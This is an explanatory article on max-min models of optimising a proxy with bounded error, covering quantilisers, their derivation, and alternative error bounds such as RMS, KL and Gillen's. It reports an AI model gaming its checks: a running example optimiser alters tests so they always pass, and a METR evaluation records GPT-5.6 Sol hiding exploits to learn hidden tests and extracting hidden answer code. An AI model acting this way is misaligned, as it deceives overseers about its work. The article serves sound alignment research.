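# Max-min models of optimising a proxy with bounded error, and their limits as an account of reward misspecification

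## What is being modelled when a proxy is called true utility plus error?

Proxy optimisation means choosing actions by a measurable stand-in for what one actually wants. A school that wants well-educated pupils works towards exam results, and a software team that wants a reliable program works towards passing a suite of automatic tests. The stand-in often stops being a good guide once people work towards it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical to write a reward function that perfectly captures a complex real-world task, so they often prefer to treat the reward as a proxy for the objective rather than as its definition.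 Reward misspecification means that the function the system optimises differs from the one its designers intended.

Max-min models are one mathematical treatment of the gap between a proxy and true utility. They assume that the proxy's errors are unknown but limited in size, and look for the policy that does best when the errors fall in the worst possible places within that limit. Some people who use these models doubt that this worst-case assumption is justified.

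### The notation, with five actions

Write V(a) for the true utility of an action a, meaning how good the action is by the designer's own standard. The optimiser cannot observe V. It works with a proxy utility U(a), and the error is the difference between the two:

e(a) = U(a) − V(a)

U overrates the action when the error is positive and underrates it when the error is negative. The letters U and V follow *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a term coined by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

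The definition can be rearranged as U = V + e, or "true utility plus error". This equation requires almost no assumptions, because any two functions differ by some third function. Every proxy is therefore the true utility plus an error, provided that both use the same scale. (Scale matters a little because doubling every value of U changes the errors but not how U ranks actions.) The equation becomes a model only when we add assumptions about e.

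Suppose a program is failing its automatic tests and an optimiser has five possible responses. The numbers below are invented. U rewards passing tests, and V is what the program's owner cares about. The γ column is the share of cases in which ordinary programmers choose each response.

| Action | γ | U | V | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the bug to a colleague | 0.40 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Patch the line that crashes | 0.30 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
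| Rewrite the faulty function | 0.20 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Trace and fix the underlying cause | 0.08 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Alter the tests so that they always pass | 0.02 | 10 | −10 | 20 |

An optimiser that maximises U alters the tests. That action has the highest score, the largest error and the lowest true utility. But U is a good proxy for the other four actions in the table, which it ranks exactly as V does.

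The column γ is the base distribution, a distribution over ordinary actions on which the proxy is known to be fairly accurate. Here the average size of the error under γ is 0.40 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1. A designer might know this figure, or an upper limit on it, without knowing any of the individual errors. The known bound k is that assumed limit, usually stated as

E<sub>a∼γ</sub> |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ k

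where E<sub>a∼γ</sub> stands for the average over actions drawn from γ. With k = 1, the designer knows that U is right to within one point on average, over the things programmers ordinarily do. The weak spot is easy to see in the last row. An error of 20 adds only 0.4 to the average, because programmers so rarely alter the tests.

Many true utilities are compatible with the same U, γ and k, and together they make up the uncertainty set. The V in the table is one member. Another equals U for every action except fixing the underlying cause, which is worth −4 instead of 8 (perhaps because the "fix" breaks something that no test covers). That error of 12 on an action with probability 0.08 contributes 0.96 to the average error, which is within the bound, so the designer can't rule this utility out.

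A policy p is a probability distribution over actions. Always taking one particular action is the special case in which that action has probability 1. The max-min rule scores each policy by its lowest expected true utility anywhere in the uncertainty set, then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest:

choose p to maximise the minimum, over all V in the uncertainty set, of E<sub>a∼p</sub>[V(a)]

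People often picture the minimum as an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the worst V that the bound allows. This adversary is a mathematical device, and nobody in the example has to want to harm the programmer.

Under this rule, always altering the tests has a guaranteed value of −40, since an error of 50 on an action with probability 0.02 exactly uses up the bound. Always fixing the underlying cause has a guaranteed value of −4.5, by the same arithmetic with an error of 12.5. Imitating the programmers, by drawing actions from γ itself, yields an average U of 4.04, and true utility can fall short of that by at most 1, so the guaranteed value is 3.04. The rule therefore ranks imitation above always fixing the cause, even though fixing the cause is the best action in the table. The designer has not seen column V, and the rule ranks policies only by the value that U, γ and k guarantee.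 The policy with the best guarantee, better than that of imitation, is a quantiliser, an agent that samples from γ restricted to the top fraction q of actions as ranked by U.

### Selecting for noise, and leaving familiar ground

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named an older reason to distrust the highest score, one that requires neither an adversary nor an odd action like altering the tests. If someone estimates the value of each of several options without bias and chooses the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because an upward error makes an option more likely to be chosen. In the paper's example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect the chosen option to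 fall short of its estimate by 0.85. With thirty such options, the expected shortfall is about 2.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic, but the choice itself may be good. If every estimate is equally noisy and the options are otherwise alike, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, though one should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate.

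That comfort depends on the noise being equal across actions. In an example from *Goodhart's Curse*, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five more are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten belongs to a bad action about nine times in ten, because only the bad actions' estimates vary enough to reach $50 or $100 by luck. A maximiser therefore usually chooses badly here. It selects for high values of U, not for errors, but upward errors are concentrated where U is high.

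Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with a prior expectation so that noisy estimates count for less. This works if one knows how noisy each estimate is. *Goodhart's Curse* objects that a wide enough search will also find the places where the prior or the noise estimate is wrong.

The altered tests are a different kind of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish "regressional" from "extremal" failure. Regressional failure is selection for noise, as in the optimiser's curse, and they regard it as unavoidable whenever the measure is inexact. In extremal failure, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Years of accurate readings in ordinary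 weather would not reveal this error. Similarly, passing tests is good evidence of working code as long as people leave the tests alone.

The two failures call for different responses. With equal noise, one can still take the top-scoring action and expect less of it. If the proxy breaks down outside familiar territory, the top-scoring action is bad, and one should avoid it rather than just expect less of it. The equation U = V + e uses e for both. The known bound partly reflects familiarity, since it limits errors tightly where γ puts a lot of probability and hardly at all where γ puts little. But it does not distinguish chance fluctuations from systematic breakdowns, and the max-min rule applies the same caution to both.

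### A measured case

In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run on the same set-up.

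In the notation above, U is the raw task score and V is success within the rules. If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, the model's estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The second figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

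The 11.3-hour estimate, which counts cheating runs as failures, may also be wrong. A run that cheated reveals little about whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate what the model can do. Some cheating may also have gone undetected, which would make the estimate too high. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it got 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR considers none of the figures robust. The case shows that U and V can be far apart on a system in current use, and that evaluators who try to measure V may only get another estimate. The gap between time horizons is not an average error under any base distribution, so it does not give a value of k.

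### Where the formulation comes from

The researcher Jessica Taylor introduced the max-min version of this problem in two short posts, which the topic page *Quantilization* dates to September 2015 and January 2016. In the first, Taylor supposed that actions have an unknown cost, asked how to gain as much utility as possible while limiting how much costlier one's behaviour could be than ordinary behaviour, and proposed quantilisers as the answer. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's formal treatment, an agent that picks at random from the top 10% of actions is guaranteed to incur at most ten times the expected cost of drawing from γ. In the second post, Taylor reinterpreted the cost as error. U is then an estimate of an unknown true utility, accurate on average under γ, and the quantiliser is the policy with the best guaranteed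 value when an adversary picks the true utility.

Jeremy Gillen reached a similar result years later and found Taylor's proof only shortly before publishing his own. His post, *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), used a different bound on the proxy's reliability and presented the result as a case for conservative optimisation, which means deliberately optimising the proxy less than one could. A commenter objected that almost every regulariser (a penalty for moving away from γ) is optimal for some max-min problem, so this does little to recommend a cautious method unless people need to solve that problem. Gillen agreed, and replied that the most novel part of his post was an argument that people do need to solve this one.

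By May 2023 Gillen sounded less sure. Alex Altair had posted a question, listed on the topic page *Mild Optimization*, about why quantilisers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution. The question is reasonable, since in the table an agent that samples from the top 10% of γ still alters the tests one time in five. Gillen answered that quantilising maximises a lower bound on expected true utility, given a bound on the proxy's average error under γ, and that differently shaped bounds can make it optimal to remove the top. He then asked why anyone should consider the worst case over true utilities. He explained that we face an optimiser that maximises true utility plus error, and that one way to simplify this is to let an adversary choose the error within a known bound. He added that he was not happy with that explanation and hoped others would look for alternatives.

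The quantiliser follows from U, γ, k and the max-min rule, so his unease does not affect the mathematics. But an agent's designer could accept the proof and still ask why the agent's behaviour should depend on the worst V in the uncertainty set when nobody chooses that V. This leaves open whether the max-min model gives a reason for conservative optimisation or only describes it exactly.

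## How does an unknown error become a max-min problem, and what is its solution?

Taylor's 2016 formulation applies the max-min rule to every V for which the average of |U − V| under γ is at most k. The policy p is chosen first, then the adversary chooses V, and then an action is drawn at random from p. Although the inner minimum is over infinitely many functions V, it has a short formula, and the best policy follows from it.

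### Where the adversary puts the error

The adversary never gains by raising an action's true utility V above its proxy value U, because doing so uses up part of the bound and can only help the policy. We therefore need only consider cases where V ≤ U for every action. Every error e = U − V is then nonnegative, the bound becomes E<sub>γ</sub>[e] ≤ k, and the policy's expected true utility is E<sub>p</sub>[U] − E<sub>p</sub>[e]. The adversary chooses e to make E<sub>p</sub>[e] as large as possible.

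Think of k as a budget. Lowering V by one point on an action a costs γ(a) of the budget and takes p(a) off the policy's expected utility. The damage per unit of budget is therefore p(a)/γ(a). This is the density ratio, or how many times likelier the policy makes an action than γ does. An adversary with a fixed budget spends all of it where the ratio is highest. In symbols,

E<sub>p</sub>[e] = Σ<sub>a</sub> γ(a) e(a) × p(a)/γ(a) ≤ k × max<sub>a</sub> p(a)/γ(a)

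An error of k/γ(a) on the action with the highest ratio, and no error anywhere else, reaches this limit. So the inner minimum is

guaranteed value of p = E<sub>p</sub>[U] − k × max<sub>a</sub> p(a)/γ(a)

The first term rewards a policy for a high proxy score, and the second penalises it for its largest departure from γ, however small the others are.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) uses the same fact to make the problem computable. Each of the adversary's basic moves puts the whole penalty in one place, and every other allocation is a mixture of these moves. With finitely many actions, the max-min problem therefore becomes a linear program with one constraint for each place the adversary could put the whole penalty. Computers can solve linear programs efficiently. Kosoy proves the result for a more general setting in which actions lead from one state to another.

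If p gives any probability to an action that γ never takes, the adversary can lower V for that action without adding to the bounded error, so the policy has no guarantee. An agent under this rule will therefore never take an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, even an excellent one.

The absolute value in the bound matters too. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studies a version that limits only the signed average of e, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If V can also exceed U by any amount, every policy except γ then has an unbounded worst case. Consider again the agent that always fixes the underlying cause of a bug, which ordinary programmers do 8% of the time. The adversary can make that fix 1,000 points worse, which shifts the signed average by 80, and offset the shift by making "hand the bug to a colleague"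 200 points better, since programmers do that 40% of the time. The agent never hands over the bug, so it takes the loss without the gain. Under Taylor's bound, the 200-point improvement would add another 80 to the average error instead of offsetting the first 80.

### The best policy for a given maximum ratio

Suppose a policy's highest density ratio is 1/q, for some q between 0 and 1. Its penalty is k/q, and no action has probability above γ(a)/q. We then need to find the policy with the highest average U under those caps.

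The optimal policy gives the action with the highest U its full cap of γ(a)/q, then does the same for the next highest, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. This happens once the chosen actions have a total base probability of q, and the last of them may get only the remaining probability. Any other policy would leave room under the cap of a higher-ranked action while giving probability to a lower-ranked one, so moving probability to the higher-ranked action would improve its score. The solution is γ restricted to its top fraction q, which is the q-quantiliser.

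So for any policy, some quantiliser has at least as high an average proxy score and no larger a penalty. The max-min problem therefore has a quantiliser as a solution.

Taylor had proved the main step in the 2015 version, with its unknown cost c, which is never negative. The requirement there is that, for every possible cost function, the policy's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of γ:

E<sub>p</sub>[c] ≤ E<sub>γ</sub>[c]/q, for every c ≥ 0

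Taylor shows that this requirement implies the caps. Suppose some action a* had p(a*) > γ(a*)/q. Let the cost be 1/γ(a*) on a* and zero on every other action. Its expected value is 1 under γ and p(a*)/γ(a*) under p. The latter is more than 1/q, so p violates the requirement. Hence p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, and the filling argument gives the quantiliser again. Conversely, under a policy that respects the caps, no expected cost is more than 1/q times its value under γ.

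The cost function in that proof is the one the adversary chooses in the 2016 version, with a budget of 1. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction for beginners, considers this optimality theorem more important than the general idea of keeping a policy close to a safe one. As the commenter reads it, someone who knows only that a base policy has a bounded expected loss can't do better than a quantiliser at raising reward while limiting the worst-case cost. That is correct, but knowing nothing else is a strong condition. A designer who also knew which actions were likely to be costly could use that knowledge, and the theorem would no longer describe their problem.

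### Solving for q

The designer chooses q in the 2015 version, but k determines it in the 2016 version. Taylor showed only that the 2016 solution is a quantiliser for some q, so finding the value of q takes one more step.

The q-quantiliser's guarantee is its average proxy score minus k/q. Equivalently, it is the γ-weighted sum of U over the top fraction q of actions, minus k, all divided by q. Increasing q reduces k/q but admits actions with lower scores. Including the next action makes the new guarantee a weighted average of the current guarantee and that action's proxy value, so the guarantee rises if the proxy value is above it and falls if the proxy value is below it.

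The best cut-off is therefore the point at which the two are equal. Call the proxy value there τ. The guarantee equals τ, and substituting this into the formula for the guarantee gives an equation for τ:

E<sub>γ</sub>[max(U − τ, 0)] = k

The left side is the average amount by which proxy scores exceed τ, counting actions below τ as zero. It falls as τ rises, so the equation has exactly one solution for any positive k, and q is the share of γ that scores above it. Including an action that scores exactly τ makes no difference to the guarantee. When k is large compared with the spread of proxy scores, the solution lies below the lowest score, so q = 1 and the best policy is to imitate γ.

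The threshold also has a meaning from the adversary's side. Suppose the adversary had to choose V first, and chose to shave every proxy value above τ down to τ:

V(a) = min(U(a), τ)

By the equation for τ, this uses exactly the budget k. Under this V no action is worth more than τ, so no policy can average more than τ. The quantiliser guarantees τ against every V in the uncertainty set, so it is optimal among all policies. This proof does not need the filling argument.

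The adversary puts the whole error on one action in one account and shaves many actions in the other, but both do the same damage to a quantiliser because the density ratio is 1/q for every action above the cut-off. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, found a similar pattern in a related game, where an imaginary adversary subtracts costs from an agent's payoffs and incurs an exponentially growing penalty for doing so. There the adversary's best costs leave the agent indifferent among all its actions. In Taylor's problem, the shaved V makes the agent indifferent only among the actions that score at least τ, and the rest remain worse.

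### Two worked examples

Suppose that U is uniform on [0, 1] under γ, so that any score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that k = 0.02. The average excess over τ is (1 − τ)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives τ = 0.8, so the best agent samples from the top fifth of γ. Its average proxy score is 0.9, its penalty is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, and its guarantee is 0.8. Other values of q do worse:

| q | Average proxy | Penalty k/q | Guarantee |
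|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

Reducing q below 0.2 can raise the proxy score by at most 0.1, while the penalty grows without limit as q approaches zero. For this distribution, the best q is √(2k), as long as k is at most 0.5, so cutting the average error to a quarter halves the best q. A moderate mistake about k lowers the guarantee only slightly here. If k is really 0.04, q = 0.2 still guarantees 0.70, compared with a best possible guarantee of about 0.72.

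A maximiser does much worse. Suppose γ covers 1,000 equally likely actions, with scores spread evenly up to about 1. The maximiser always takes the top-scoring action, so its density ratio is 1,000 and its penalty is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Its guarantee is about −19 if V has no floor, though a floor on how bad an action can be would change this comparison considerably. The guarantee gets worse with more actions, and it has no lower limit if the actions form a continuum. Carey points out that an agent maximising a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to human behaviour also has an unbounded worst case if it ends up taking one fixed action from a continuum.

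The program with the failing tests is a less tidy example. There k = 1, and the equation for τ becomes

0.30(4 − τ) + 0.20(6 − τ) + 0.08(8 − τ) + 0.02(10 − τ) = 1

and its solution is τ ≈ 3.73, with q = 0.6. The best agent never hands the bug to a colleague. It chooses among the other four responses in the proportions in which programmers choose them. Its guarantee of 3.73 beats the 3.04 of plain imitation. With the true utilities that the designer can't see, it would average 4.4, against 3.84 for imitation and 8 for always fixing the underlying cause.

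This agent still alters the tests one time in thirty. Removing that response would raise the average true utility from 4.4 to about 4.9, but it would lower the guarantee from 3.73 to 3.52. The agent would lose the highest proxy score and would take the other three responses more often, which raises their density ratios. The rule has no information that singles out the altered tests. Under this bound, a high proxy score never counts against an action in itself, so the rule keeps the highest-scoring actions.

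### The choice of doing nothing

Taylor's formulation also lets the agent do nothing, an option the derivation above left out. Doing nothing has a true utility of zero. The agent chooses a probability of acting before it chooses p, so the guaranteed value is that probability multiplied by the guarantee of p. The agent should therefore always act if the best quantiliser guarantees more than zero, which is the case exactly when τ is positive, and never act if it guarantees less than zero.

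For the failing program, τ reaches zero when k = 4.04, the average proxy score of ordinary programmers. The agent should act at k = 1, but if k exceeds 4.04, it should leave the bug alone because even imitation might do more harm than good. An agent that could only do nothing or always alter the tests should do nothing, because altering the tests has a guarantee of −40.

The option not to act makes the zero point of the utility scale matter. Adding 5 to every value of U and V doesn't change which quantiliser is best, but it could turn a negative τ into a positive one and so change the decision about whether to act. The designer has to set zero at the value of inaction and know that value exactly, because the adversary can't change it. This is reasonable for an assistant that can decline a task without causing harm, but less so where inaction has consequences, such as leaving a serious fault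 in a program that people are using.

### Why the solution is random

In ordinary decision theory an agent never needs to randomise. As Ortega and Lee note, expected utility is linear in the probabilities a policy assigns to actions, so some single action always does at least as well as any mixture. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* asks why an agent shouldn't always take the action at the 95th percentile instead of randomising.

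With 1,000 equally likely actions and k = 0.02, the adversary would put its whole budget on that action and lower its true utility by 20. The guarantee would be 0.95 − 20, or about −19, almost the same as the maximiser's. A more modest action provides no protection if the agent is certain to take it. The quantiliser spreads its choice over 200 actions. The adversary can still take 20 points off one of them, but the agent has only a 1 in 200 chance of picking it, so the expected loss is 0.1.

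The same effect occurs in problems that don't involve proxies. *Robust Revenue Maximization Under Minimal Statistical Information* (2019) gives the example of a seller who must set a price without knowing which of two populations the buyer comes from. In one, everybody would pay exactly 1. In the other, half would pay 2 and half would pay nothing. A fixed price of 1 guarantees an expected revenue of 1/2, and no other fixed price guarantees more. If the seller instead charges 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, the expected revenue is 2/3 for either population, so an adversary who chooses the population cannot lower it.

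All of this depends on the adversary knowing the policy but not the draw. If it could see the drawn action before setting V, it would take 20 points off that action, and the quantiliser's guarantee would be 0.9 − 20, again about −19. The assumption that it can't see the draw is easy to accept, because the designer's real preferences don't change in response to a random number generator. They don't change in response to the policy either, although the model lets the adversary choose V in response to it.

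The guarantee also covers only the average value before an action is drawn. In the worst case, an agent that draws once has a 1 in 200 chance of an action that is 20 points worse than its score, and randomising doesn't make that outcome any less bad. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) notes that random decisions suit a decision maker who will take several actions and cares about their total, because the draws then hedge against one another. An agent taking a single irreversible action needs another reason to judge by the average, such as a belief that V already measures how much a small risk of disaster matters.

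### Building one

A designer rarely has a list of all actions with their base probabilities. Another commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests training a model to produce actions the designer trusts, for example by imitating people, and using it in place of γ. The designer draws many samples from the model, scores them with the proxy to estimate the cutoff for the top fraction, and then keeps drawing until a sample reaches that cutoff. The commenter says a simpler method is almost as good: drawing N actions and taking the one with the highest proxy score.

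This shortcut, taking the best of N draws, can multiply an action's probability by at most N, so the penalty is at most kN. In the uniform example the best choice is N = 6, with an average proxy score of 0.86, a penalty of 0.12 and a guarantee of about 0.74. A quantiliser with the same penalty has an average proxy score of 0.92 and guarantees about 0.80. The shortcut's guarantee is lower because the adversary's penalty depends on the highest density ratio, and the shortcut reaches a ratio of 6 only at the very top of the range.

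Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. To build them, he ranked human demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the best ones. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, and the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. A reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy leant over and fell. In all three tasks, the reinforcement learning agent scored well on the proxy but badly on the true reward, and the quantilisers did better. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball.

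Pinball was the task most favourable to quantilisers in theory, because it was the only one where the proxy could overrate play but never underrate it. Carey suggests that practice may depart from the theorem because the learner has only samples from γ, and because the network only approximates the quantiliser that the theorem describes.

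## How does the answer change with the way the error is bounded?

The quantiliser is the best policy when the designer knows only that the average size of the error under γ is at most k. A different bound on the error gives a different best policy. The guarantee is still E<sub>p</sub>[U] minus the largest E<sub>p</sub>[e] that the bound allows. The subtracted term acts as a penalty on p, and its form depends on the bound.

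### A limit on every action

Suppose the designer knows that the error is at most k in size on every action. The adversary then lowers every action's value by k, and every policy loses exactly k. The penalty is the same for all policies, so the best policy is the one that maximises the proxy score. If U is uniform on [0, 1] under γ and k = 0.02, taking the top action guarantees a value of 0.98.

This holds however large k is. In the example of the failing program, the largest error is 20, so the bound is true with k = 20. Altering the tests then has a guarantee of 10 − 20 = −10, and fixing the underlying cause has a guarantee of 8 − 20 = −12. The max-min rule therefore selects altering the tests, the worst action available. So neither uncertainty about V nor worst-case reasoning implies caution on its own.

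A designer might set a separate limit k(a) on the error for each action, and the rule would then choose the action with the highest U(a) − k(a). If the limit were 20 for altering the tests and 1 for everything else, the agent would fix the cause. That is a better choice, but the agent still optimises a more pessimistic score as hard as it can. The max-min rule starts to favour spreading probability over several actions when they share one error budget, because the adversary must then decide how to allocate it.

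### Root-mean-square error

The second bound limits the square root of the average squared error:

√E<sub>γ</sub>[e²] ≤ k

Squaring gives more weight to error concentrated in one place. The error of 20 on altering the tests adds only 0.4 to the average error under γ, but 8 to the average squared error.

The policy's loss is E<sub>p</sub>[e] = E<sub>γ</sub>[r × e], where r(a) = p(a)/γ(a) is the density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the root-mean-squares of r and e under γ. Since the root-mean-square error is at most k, the loss is at most k√E<sub>γ</sub>[r²]. The adversary reaches this limit by making the error on each action proportional to r(a).

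The usual name for this kind of departure from γ is the χ² divergence (chi-squared divergence), defined as χ² = E<sub>γ</sub>[(r − 1)²]. Because r averages 1 under γ, E<sub>γ</sub>[r²] equals 1 + χ², and so

guaranteed value of p = E<sub>p</sub>[U] − k√(1 + χ²)

To find the best policy, consider giving an action slightly more probability. The gain is U(a), and the penalty rises by k × r(a)/√(1 + χ²). At the optimum the difference between the two must be the same for every action the policy uses, since otherwise moving probability between them would help. Call that common value τ. Then r(a) is proportional to U(a) − τ, and actions that score below τ get no probability:

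p(a)/γ(a) is proportional to max(U(a) − τ, 0)

As with the average-error bound, τ is also the guarantee. An adversary who lowers every proxy value above τ to τ reaches the error bound exactly when E<sub>γ</sub>[max(U − τ, 0)²] = k². For U uniform and k = 0.02, this gives (1 − τ)³/3 = 0.0004, so τ is about 0.894. The density ratio rises linearly from zero at U = τ to about 19 at U = 1.

If the designer bounds the average of the error raised to the power m, the density ratio is proportional to max(U − τ, 0)^(m − 1). For m = 1 this gives the quantiliser's flat step, and for m = 2 it gives the straight line. As m grows, the bound approaches a limit on the error of every action, and the policy approaches maximising U.

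The failing program shows how this affects a dangerous top action. The proxy's true root-mean-square error is √8.6, or about 2.93. A designer who knows only that figure about the errors gets an agent that alters the tests about 8% of the time. The quantiliser, based on an average error of 1, did so about 3% of the time. Both bounds are true of the same proxy, but the average bound lets the adversary put an error of 50 on altering the tests, while the root-mean-square bound allows only about 21, so the agent has less reason to avoid that action. The root-mean-square bound also gives a lower guarantee, 1.99 against 3.73. A designer who knew both figures could impose both bounds and would do at least as well as with either alone.

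### An exponential average

The last of the four bounds is

β × log E<sub>γ</sub>[exp(e/β)] ≤ k

where β is a positive number in the same units as utility. Errors much smaller than β count roughly as they do in an ordinary average, while overratings much larger than β count exponentially. As β approaches zero, the left side approaches the largest overrating on any action. As β grows without limit, it approaches the signed average of e, the bound under which every policy except γ has an unbounded worst case.

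The matching penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p, γ) = E<sub>p</sub>[log(p(a)/γ(a))]

It measures how much likelier the policy typically makes the actions it takes, on a logarithmic scale. Because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, the following inequality holds for every policy and every error:

E<sub>p</sub>[e] ≤ β × KL(p, γ) + β × log E<sub>γ</sub>[exp(e/β)]

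The last term is at most k, so the loss is at most β × KL + k, and the adversary attains this with e = β × log(p/γ) + k. The guarantee is therefore

guaranteed value of p = E<sub>p</sub>[U] − β × KL(p, γ) − k

Applying the same inequality with U in place of e shows which policy is best. The highest possible value of E<sub>p</sub>[U] − β × KL is β × log E<sub>γ</sub>[exp(U/β)], and the policy that reaches it is

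p(a) proportional to γ(a) × exp(U(a)/β)

The chosen policy never entirely excludes an action that γ takes. The choice also no longer depends on k, only on β, because k lowers every guarantee by the same amount. A designer who learns that k is ten times larger than expected should not change how the agent acts, unless the agent also has the option of doing nothing.

Developers use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train a language model to score highly on it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe how developers commonly subtract from the reward a multiple of the trained model's KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep the trained model where the reward is accurate. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly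 an Adversary*, derive the uncertainty set that corresponds to this penalty, which is the exponential bound with k = 0.

Their analysis shows that the bound, oddly, lets the adversary compensate for lowering some rewards by raising others. In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid earns 5 points for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the worst-case reward makes the correct move less valuable and the moves towards the water more valuable. This kind of offsetting ruined the signed-average bound, but here it is limited, because underrating an action, however badly, can only reduce that action's contribution to the exponential average to zero.

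### The four answers side by side

The table below applies all four bounds to the same problem, with U uniform on [0, 1] under γ and k = 0.02. The last row also uses β = 0.1. The final column shows what a plain maximiser could guarantee in the earlier case of 1,000 equally likely actions.

| What is bounded by k | Penalty | Best density ratio p/γ | Highest ratio | Best guarantee | Maximiser's guarantee |
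|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on every action | k | All probability on the top score | Unlimited | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average error | k × highest ratio | Constant above τ, zero below | 5 | 0.80 | −19 |
| Root-mean-square error | k√(1 + χ²) | Proportional to max(U − τ, 0) | 19 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Exponential average of the error | β × KL + k | Proportional to exp(U/β) | 10 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Imitating γ guarantees 0.48 under each of the bounds, because all four penalties equal k when p = γ. The penalties differ in how quickly they grow as the policy moves away from γ. For a maximiser choosing among N equally likely actions, the penalty stays at k under the first bound and grows in proportion to N under the second, √N under the third and log N under the fourth.

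The guarantees in the table don't show which bound is best, because the designers know different amounts about the error. An error of at most 0.02 everywhere implies a root-mean-square error of at most 0.02, which in turn implies an average error of at most 0.02. Of these three designers, the one with a limit on every action therefore knows the most, and the one with a limit on the average error knows the least. The last row also depends on β. With β = 0.1, the exponential policy has the same average proxy score as the quantiliser, 0.90, but it makes the very top actions ten times as likely as they are under γ, compared with five times for the quantiliser.

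That extra weight at the top can be harmful. In the failing program, a KL penalty with β = 1 produces an agent that alters the tests 57% of the time and has an average true utility of about −2.6. The exponential bound holds there only with k at about 16, which makes the guarantee about −9.4. This problem can't be seen from the formula for the best policy, because k doesn't appear in it. With β raised to 4, the agent alters the tests about 8% of the time.

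Many other penalties have similar solutions. The *f-divergences*, a family of measures of departure from γ, include both KL and χ². For f-divergences that meet certain conditions, *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) gives the best policy in closed form, with a density ratio that is an increasing function of the proxy score minus a constant. These policies therefore all favour actions with higher proxy scores, relative to γ, even when the scores are suspiciously high.

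### Gillen's bound and cutting off the top

Gillen's bound can do that, because it takes account of how reliable the proxy is for each action. The proxy in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* is a density φ rather than a single number. For each action (Gillen has whole plans of behaviour in mind), φ is a curve over the values that its true utility might have. The curve is narrow where the proxy is confident and wide where it isn't. The bound is

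E<sub>a∼γ</sub>[−log φ(V(a) | a)] ≤ B

The negative log density is small when the true value lies where the curve is high, and large when it lies in a thin tail. The bound therefore limits how improbable the true utility can be under the proxy's distribution, on average over ordinary actions. People often train models to minimise this quantity, so a designer might already have a measurement of it.

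A simplified version shows why the policy can drop the actions with the highest proxy utility. Let φ be a normal curve for each action, centred on U(a) with standard deviation σ(a), and ignore the constants that make the curves integrate to 1. Gillen's bound then limits the average of (e/σ)², where e/σ is the error in standard deviations. Where σ is large, the adversary can lower the true utility a lot while using little of the error the bound allows.

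Suppose, in the failing-program example, that σ is 1 for the four ordinary responses and 20 for altering the tests, perhaps because the proxy was trained on few examples of that, and that the average of (e/σ)² is at most 1, which is true of the V in the table. The best agent by Gillen's method rewrites the faulty function 71% of the time, fixes the underlying cause 29% of the time, and never alters the tests. Its guarantee is 4.68 and its average true utility is about 5.9, compared with 4.4 for the quantiliser based on average error.

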